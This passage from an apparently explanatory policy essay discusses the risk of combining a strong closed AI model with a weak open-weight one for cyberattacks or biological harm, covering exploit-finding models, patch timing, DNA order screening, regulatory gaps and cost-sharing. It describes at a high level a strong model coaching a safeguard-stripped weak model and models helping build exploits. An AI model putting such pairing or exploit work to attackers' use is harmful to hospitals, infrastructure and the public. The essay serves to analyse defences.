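Patching removes the flaw that an attack depends on, so it protects against attackers who never use a platform. Strong models can speed it up. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model that finds exploitable flaws and develops fixes. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, the model found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. It also helped develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI sent 304 critical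 findings to the software's maintainers with proposed patches. The outlet cautions that independent verification is limited.

The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, put the cost of the Linux work at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. That is cheap for such widely used software, but the figure excludes the time maintainers spend checking reports and organisations spend installing updates.

Those later steps may matter most. Publishing a fix can also help an attacker, as Epoch AI's result with GLM-5.3 showed. If an attacker needs two days to build an exploit from a published fix and an organisation takes 30 days to install it, the organisation is exposed for 28 days. Better models that cut the attacker's time to one day would raise the exposure to 29 days, but installing the fix within ten days would cut it to eight or nine, depending on the attacker's speed. In this example, faster installation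 therefore reduces exposure more than slowing the attacker by a day. However, a hospital or power company may have to test every update before it can safely install it, which slows installation.

DNA suppliers can screen orders and refuse to make sequences that match something hazardous. This can keep dangerous biological material from an attacker even if a pair of models has given them perfect instructions.

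Tse and colleagues include mandatory checks on DNA orders among the measures that make a society more resilient. A mandate would make it harder to avoid the checks by choosing a supplier that does not screen, at least where the rule applies. It would also subject legitimate pathogen researchers to extra checks and delays. Screening covers only harms that require ordering DNA, and persuasion and fraud don't depend on a similar step that a few suppliers control.

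### Do laws and company frameworks cover combinations?

The main rules that Tse and colleagues describe assign duties to the provider of a particular model. They report that the EU's code of practice requires providers of openly licensed general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A provider could include tests of its model paired with others in its evaluation, but none of the duties they list is specifically about combinations of models. They also say that under the code, someone who modifies a model can become its provider if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, but pairing two models does not in itself modify either one.

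OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's own risk levels, has two tests for the Critical level in cybersecurity. The first is whether a model can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. The second is whether it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from only a general goal. Both tests measure what one model can do by itself, so a strong model could make a weak one much more dangerous without meeting either.

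The framework by Tse and colleagues comes closer because it calls for developers to compare a new open-weight model with existing tools and closed models. But neither it nor DeepSeek's release policy requires testing what the new model can do with a closed model's help.

Companies could add joint testing to these frameworks without redefining safety. A company could run a paired test alongside its existing evaluations and compare the result with the level of risk it already considers unacceptable. Deciding which company has to act if the pair fails would be harder, because each could blame the other's model.

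### Who should bear the cost?

Closed-model providers are an obvious choice to help reduce the risk because they earn money from the strong model and can monitor its use. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of the social costs of misuse because they profit from beneficial use, but that there is no legal way to make them do so. A provider could reply that its model did only harmless work, and that stricter controls would mainly burden honest customers.

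The weak model will carry out the malicious part, and nobody can recall it once its developer has published it. That is a strong reason to expect the developer to test it carefully before release, but a weaker reason to hold the developer responsible for everything that follows, because someone else may have removed the model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues say that responsibility for harm from modified models remains unsettled. Under their framework, developers, hosting platforms and later users would all have to do more. This division of work would suit Z.AI as a publisher of open-weight models, but it also reflects who still has some control after release.

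The people who defend targets can often prevent harm most directly, but they did not create the risk and may have little money. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour defences at the target, acknowledge that such defences place a heavy burden on the rest of society. For example, realistic fake images force everyone to be more careful about what they believe.

Others can pay the party that can act most cheaply. Suppose the maintainers of a widely used program can fix a flaw for $5,000. Without the fix, 1,000 hospitals would each have to spend $2,000 to protect themselves, or $2 million in total. The maintainers should therefore do the work, but they may be volunteers. Model developers, the hospitals or a government could pay them.

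OpenAI already pays for some work of this kind. It told reporters that it was using a significant amount of its computing power to find and patch flaws in open-source software for free, and it is backing a $1 billion programme that subsidises its cyber tools for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. Fortune also reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The subsidy may help organisations that could not otherwise afford the tools, but it is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which defenders qualify.
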